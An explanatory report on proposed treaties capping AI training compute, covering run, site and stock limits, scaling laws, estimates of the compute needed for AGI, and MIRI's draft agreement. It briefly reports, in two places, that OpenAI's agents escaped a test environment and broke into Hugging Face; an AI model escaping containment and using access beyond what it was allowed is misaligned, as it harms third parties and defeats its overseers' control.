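# Global limits on AI computing power: what a treaty would restrict, and whether it would prevent artificial general intelligence

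## Computing power and the three things a treaty could limit

Companies build the most capable AI systems by running large numbers of specialised chips for months at a time. Some researchers want governments to agree on an international limit to this computing power, usually shortened to "compute", to stop or delay artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and "superintelligence" as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

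No such treaty exists. The governments of the United States and China, home to the leading developers, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as the science magazine Nautilus reported in autumn 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft of an agreement but concede that the political will for it is missing.

The proposals also differ in what they would limit. A treaty could cap the computing that goes into one model, the number of chips in one place, or the total number of AI chips in the world, and each limit would affect developers quite differently.

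### Training, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, in essence a list of numbers called weights that determine the model's output for a given input. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, far too many to set by hand, so developers set them through a training run. A program feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many batches, which together contain an enormous amount of data.

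The chips can divide the work within one such step, but the steps run one after another, and every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can start. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs tens of thousands of chips that communicate as a single system, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. This is why a limit on the size of data centres could affect training.

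Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good score.

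Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the chips perform inference, and the model's weights don't change. A halt to new training would therefore leave existing models in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* makes this point to correct the common misunderstanding that slowing AI down means switching off the chatbots people already have.

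Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts that are then scored, and producing them is inference. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. If only the small model's training counted, a developer could report a small training run for a model that owed most of its ability to the large one. A limit on training therefore needs a rule for what to count. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for halting development short of AGI, proposes that a distilled model's total include the training of both the small model and the larger one that supplied its data.

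### The compute formula

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros.

FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed each second. Confusing the two is the most common way to misread a proposal. A total suits training because training ends, but a speed is better for a chatbot service, which runs indefinitely. *Keep the Future Human* therefore gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. A cluster running at that inference limit would perform 10²⁷ operations, the training limit, in about 116 days.

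AI chips vary widely in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Chip counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000 in 2025, or a little over $30,000 each.

With these units, the basic formula is short:

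**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds**

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they do less useful computing than their peak speed suggests. All the conversions that follow assume 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for each H100-equivalent. This figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format that chips process quickly, and about 50% utilisation, meaning that the chip does about half the work it could at its peak. Scher and colleagues make the same two assumptions in estimating training costs, although for a newer chip.

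Real training runs will depart from this assumption. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets roughly half as many operations from the same chip, and utilisation varies with the network and the software. Any duration calculated this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is tolerable when the limits under discussion differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, according to an outside estimate that William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Nautilus. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, 100,000 of them would run at 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s. Four months is about 10⁷ seconds and six months about 1.6 × 10⁷, so the total comes to between 1 × 10²⁷ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The true figure is probably higher, since the chips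 in a new data centre are likely to be faster than H100s.

A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total computation by running them longer. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 116 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents, under 12 days with a million, and a little more than three years with 10,000. If a treaty limited only the number of chips or only the training time, a developer could compensate by increasing the other.

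### Run limits, site limits and stock limits

A run limit is a ceiling on the training compute of any one model. It caps the product in the formula, so the developer may choose any combination of chips and time that stays under the ceiling. It does not limit the number of models, the number of chips or the amount of inference. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in less than 12 days. The cluster's owner could train about thirty such models in a year, but could not put the whole year's computing into one model.

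A site limit caps the number of chips in one data centre or connected cluster. It can also cap electric power, as a rough proxy for the number of chips. It doesn't restrict how long the chips run. A developer with a permitted site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could still train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by running the chips for three years, unless the treaty also had a run limit. The developer might also own several sites, and how much that would help depends on how well training works across the distance between them.

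A stock limit restricts the number of AI chips in the world, whoever owns them and whatever they are used for. It could be a fixed total or a halt to making more. It caps the total training and inference that can run at one time, but not the computation that goes into any one model, because it does not govern how owners divide up the chips. For example, ten million H100-equivalents would have a combined speed of 10²² useful FLOP/s. A government that could link them all for one purpose would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 28 hours, though nobody could do this in practice.

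The difference between a run limit and a stock limit grows with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Both sides could keep these promises while their computing power grew. A country that cheated late in the pause would then need less time to advance secretly than one that cheated early, even though neither side's AI had improved in the meantime. A stock limit would prevent that growth, but it would also restrict every other use of the chips.

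Many proposals mention training runs, clusters and chips together, but often they limit only one of the three. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. This regime caps only training. The cluster rule determines where monitoring applies but doesn't limit the size of a monitored data centre, and the tracking keeps chips from going missing without limiting how many are made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a global cap on training runs, which states would enforce through chips, clusters and supply chains.

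### Bans, reporting thresholds and who is bound

A proposal can use a FLOP threshold to ban training runs or only to require their registration. The example in *Keep the Future Human* does both. Training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP would have to stop, and companies operating in the United States would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a regulator.

Other thresholds do not prohibit any training. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above a compute threshold, according to an unofficial summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant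 risk of catastrophic harm. Under such a law, a company could train a model of any size but would risk being unable to sell it.

A treaty commits states, which then have to control the companies on their territory, while a national law reaches only one country's companies and trade. The Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports. This resembles a stock limit, but other countries could keep building.

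A national measure might still be a first step. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the American executive ask companies to halt their largest runs, then urge other countries to do the same and warn that the pause may end if they refuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a short domestic pause could exploit the fact that most frontier development is in the United States, but treats a long moratorium as a separate undertaking. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If that is roughly right, a national law could delay AGI only briefly, and a lasting limit would require an agreement among states.

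A company can also pause on its own. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security. That September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. But the company decides when such a pause ends. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

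### From the 2023 open letter to the statements of November 2026

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months "the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, but the laboratories carried on. The letter defined the limit by comparison with GPT-4 and gave no figure in FLOP.

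Later in 2023, a draft treaty turned the idea into a proposal for a global cap on training compute. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a much more detailed draft, whose central provision is a run limit.

The next large appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, on 28 July 2026. An early copy had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on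 the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

It helped that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

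The statement sets no ceiling and asks no company to slow down now, so signing it does not imply support for a compute treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause but want the option of one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that they also disagree in their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's page that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

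In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed halting production of chips that can train new frontier models and instead making chips that only run existing ones. Three of them defended the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Two company statements on 30 November proposed different approaches. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation to slow frontier AI development but rejected a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

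## Why artificial general intelligence might need very large training runs

A limit on computing power can prevent AGI only if building AGI takes a great deal of computing. One reason to think it does is that a language model's prediction error, called its loss, falls predictably as the developer uses more compute to train it, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. The most capable models so far have also come from some of the largest training runs, so AGI may require even larger runs, which only a few companies and governments could carry out.

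The argument does not establish how many FLOP it would take to train an AGI, which is the figure negotiators would most like to have. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher.

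### How loss falls with compute

Developers break text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

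Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google's laboratory DeepMind to find out how loss depends on a model's size and its data. The models ranged from 70 million to 16 billion weights and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. This formula described the results:

**L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ**

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model with unlimited data would make some errors. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

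Training compute, C, follows from the same two quantities:

**C ≈ 6ND**

For each token, the chips perform two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that most developers were building models too large for their data. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, although any FLOP ceiling would have allowed both models or prohibited both.

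The constants in the original paper were wrong because the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. They implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again, which gave about 20.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
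|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

At 20 tokens per weight, C is about 120N², so N, the number of weights, is about the square root of C/120. The next table applies this to two training runs and gives their predicted loss, using the corrected constants. The smaller run is at the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The larger is about the size of the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI.

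| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.86 | 0.05 |

The larger run uses 500 times as much compute, but its loss is only 5% lower because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of training removes. The larger run eliminates two thirds of the smaller run's loss above that floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap, so loss falls steadily, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

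The second row extrapolates the formula to more than 800 times the compute of DeepMind's largest run, which used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues already saw a slight bend in the trend at the upper end of their data. Current developers also depart from the ratio of 20. Many train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model takes less computing power to run after training. Others build models that use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N in the compute formula counts only the weights in use.

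### From lower loss to greater ability

A low loss matters only if it brings useful abilities. To test whether it does, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through many weights or a lot of data.

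On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Other researchers had suspected that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, but the jump remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it cannot be compared with the losses in the table above. Still, the finding means that anyone setting a ceiling cannot tell from a smooth loss curve where the next ability will begin.

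Other work compares compute directly with test scores instead of loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. It separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date, a proxy for methods everyone shares, and developer, a proxy for methods a company keeps to itself. With the other factors equal, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

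Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the very best models. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first part of the period, and GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last, and that growth alone could explain the whole improvement. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute.

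Scale explains well why the best models perform best, but it is a poor predictor of how good a smaller model can be. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would restrict every developer to smaller runs, where technique matters more. The figures are also limited because the data end before GPT-5 and because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

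### Training runs since 2020

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow more than 3,000-fold in five years. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, which used approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

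Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, this growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

Capability has risen over the same period, though not in step with compute. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since compute had been growing rapidly all along, better methods probably account for some of the acceleration.

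GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the rule that better models come from larger runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

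This doesn't show that larger runs had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how much pre-training compute improves test scores from eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that trend predicted. By this account, developers chose smaller models because improvements elsewhere in training were cheaper. The evidence is thin, since it compares one company's models with two from another, but it fits what OpenAI did next. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning for its 2026 model, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

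Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it scales as pre-training does, and that scores in mathematics contests, for instance, rise with the logarithm of training time. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes several times as much training as the last. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, thinks developers may already use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though he based this on what people say on Twitter. If so, the formula C ≈ 6ND now leaves out much of the compute used to train a model. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a model may make a great many attempts before it learns anything from them.

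Most frontier models of 2026 have no public estimate of training compute. OpenAI has given no FLOP figure for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. The previous section's estimate counted each chip as one H100, but they were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and are roughly two and a half times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the total could be 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra may well be on the trend, but the calculation relies on guesses about how long and how efficiently the chips ran.

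The older figures also need care. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" and thinks the true figure is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. It derived its estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the model's test scores, so using that estimate to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular.

### Attempts to estimate the compute AGI needs

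In the early 2020s, several researchers tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AGI. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy made the best-known attempt in a 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She took her reference points from biology because no such system existed to measure.

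Her lowest reference point was the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network that does as much computing per second as a brain. These ranged from roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP, depending on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. That feedback is immediate when the task is predicting a word but can take years when the task is running a business.

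Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think training on short tasks might be enough. Her lowest reference point for the computation needed was what a brain performs in a lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much and was not AGI by Scher and colleagues' definition, so 10²⁴ FLOP was evidently too little for the methods of 2025.

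Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on her work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He wanted to know how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. His model simulates investment in chips and research, and includes AI's contribution to AI research. The training compute needed for AGI is an assumption that users can vary over many powers of ten. Davidson's best guess was about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of the early 2020s. That is two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training compute would take about 13 years to reach it if it grew fivefold each year.

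Such figures go out of date quickly because they are based on the methods of a particular year. The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, and may now be falling faster.

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reasoned, without relying on biology, that a model could do an expert's work if nobody could tell its writing from the expert's over the length of a scientific paper. The loss formula can be used to calculate when this would happen. The gap between a model's loss and the floor E is the amount of evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. As the gap shrinks, the judge has to read more before deciding.

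Under the corrected formula, the gap at 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.14, and a perfect judge would need about 21 tokens to detect the model at odds of 20 to 1. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the judge would need about 64. A model would need about 10³⁹ FLOP to go undetected for 10,000 tokens, the length of a fairly long paper. Human readers are much worse than perfect judges, and Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for this. The requirement falls to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP if a human needs ten times as much text as a perfect judge, and to about 6 × 10²⁷ if a human needs a hundred times as much. The last figure is about twice the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra.

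Changing one assumption about human readers thus changes the answer by more than eleven powers of ten. The floor is also uncertain, with a standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues put at 0.03, while the gap at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only 0.05. Barnett and Besiroglu presented their method as an upper bound, since an AI might do an expert's work without being able to imitate the expert's prose. Negotiators cannot use the method, even as an upper bound, to determine whether 10²⁶ FLOP is safe.

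### The comparison with the human brain

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and it seems to need much less computing than current training runs. Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing from a colleague. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how fast a computer must be to match the brain's abilities.

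Carlsmith put most weight on a count of the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. Each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, it has to run at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He noted that he had not measured the brain's own speed in FLOP/s, an idea he considers poorly defined.

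A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, long enough for a person to learn to speak, reason and do a skilled job. Grok 4's training run is estimated to have used about 500 times as many operations, yet it produced a system less general than a person. Current methods also use experience less efficiently than people do. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

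This is the strongest objection to relying on compute limits. If a machine can be as efficient as the brain, then better methods could do without the large training runs that present methods need. At the rate assumed in the previous section, a single H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A thousand such chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, and no proposal for a global limit could reliably stop someone from using that many chips for that long.

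A common reply is that evolution shaped the structure and instincts of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison would count some of that process as training. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP counts all of it.

But evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, while a model with two trillion weights takes up about four terabytes, more than 5,000 times as much. The genome is far too small to contain a finished set of weights for the brain, so it has to contain something more compact, such as a layout and some rules for learning. Researchers might find an equivalent without repeating evolution, and they could do much of the searching in small experiments, each far below a run limit. The reply gives a good reason to think that an efficient method will be hard to find, but a weaker reason to think that the method, once found,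 would need a huge training run.

A better reply is that the estimate is uncertain. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s puts 30 years of brain activity between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Another of his approaches, which he treats as weak evidence, scales up from computer models of the retina and gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the 30-year total would be about 10³⁰ FLOP, several hundred times more than any training run so far, and the brain would not be more efficient than current AI. Carlsmith also warns that the computing needed to run a brain-like system is separate from the computing needed to train one. The comparison therefore shows only that AGI might be possible with far less compute.

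Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that scaling up language models will never produce human-level intelligence, however much compute is used. He reasons that text describes the world in little detail, and that a young child learns most of what it knows by watching and acting. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed systems that learn from sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and use those predictions to plan.

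Sutskever's doubts are milder. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do, and he thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics count against any claim that progress was about to stop, but they don't refute LeCun, because in mathematics a model can do a lot with text alone and a computer can often check the answer.

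### What a compute limit has to assume

People who disagree about scale and AGI often have different claims in mind. One is that scale is sufficient, meaning that something close to today's methods would produce AGI if given enough compute. LeCun denies this. Another is that scale is necessary, meaning that nobody could build AGI without very large training runs. The brain comparison is an argument against this. The most modest claim is that scale is the fastest route, and that AGI would arrive later without it.

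The case for a compute limit does not depend on scale alone being enough to produce AGI. If LeCun is right that larger language models would never become AGI, banning them would deprive the world of some useful products without averting much danger. The limit would then be less valuable, but this would not by itself mean that AGI could be built within it. Whether the limit would also block LeCun's alternative depends on how much compute that approach needs, which nobody has established.

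Relying on a limit to prevent AGI permanently means assuming that AGI requires more computing power than the treaty's ceiling allows, whatever methods anyone discovers while the treaty is in force. The evidence for this is poor, because it consists of trends in one family of methods, which apply only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI accepts this about its own proposal. It describes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below it with the methods available when the treaty begins, and its draft also restricts research into better methods.

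Limits on computing power could delay AGI even if scale is only the fastest route to it, and the evidence that it is the fastest is much better than the evidence that it is necessary. Companies have multiplied their largest training runs about fivefold every year at enormous cost, and would be unlikely to do so if they knew of a cheaper way that was just as fast. The length of the delay depends on how much slower the next-best route is. OpenAI's change of approach between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that developers can switch quickly when one kind of scaling becomes poor value. GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 and was the better model, despite using less training compute.

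## A limit on a single training run

One article of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets three thresholds for training. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit is aimed mainly at models that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same figures.

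The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights through search or learning. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as large searches for the best training settings if they update weights. Writing a better prompt for an existing model doesn't count, because it doesn't change the weights.

### Declaration, approval and exceptions

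If a Japanese company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, Japan would have to report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency the treaty would create. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff could examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying.

Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, even though a run of this size costs roughly $100,000. They would check that the code used only techniques from a list of approved methods, so that nobody could use the run to test a new algorithm. Either country could refuse or demand changes. Once training began, the agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

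*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but a looser procedure. An international agency, overseen by a council of 15 countries, would review each run. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run would be approved, although the agency could extend the deadline any number of times. Requiring two rivals to approve every run better assures each that the other isn't cheating, but it also lets either one block a third country's research for reasons unrelated to safety.

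Under the November draft, the agency's head could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially just the United States and China, approved it.

The agency could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity its head deemed safe, subject to a veto by either country. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The exemption depends on what the model is for, which inspectors could not determine from a FLOP count. They would have to judge from the code and data whether a supposed medical model was also learning general skills.

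Models that exist when the treaty takes effect would remain in use, however large their training runs. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Large-scale retraining is easier to prevent, which is why the treaty has a separate post-training ceiling.

For a model of Grok 4's size, that ceiling allows further training equal to only 0.02% of the original compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by post-training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The draft estimates 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The difference suggests that the post-training took several times the 10²³ FLOP that the treaty would allow, though it is rough because both figures are rounded.

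Leaving old models in use is safe only if none of them is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They accept that if a developer trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, a treaty would have to control inference as well. They made this judgement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so negotiators would need to reassess it before adopting the same clause.

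### Why the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Training compute is easier to regulate because a developer can estimate it in advance and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

Since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, MIRI chose a cautious figure. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It concedes that the world would lose a great deal of value if the limit were too low, but considers a limit that is too high very dangerous.

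MIRI also had reasons to set the limit below the frontier of the time. It thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which better methods would get more out of the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1.

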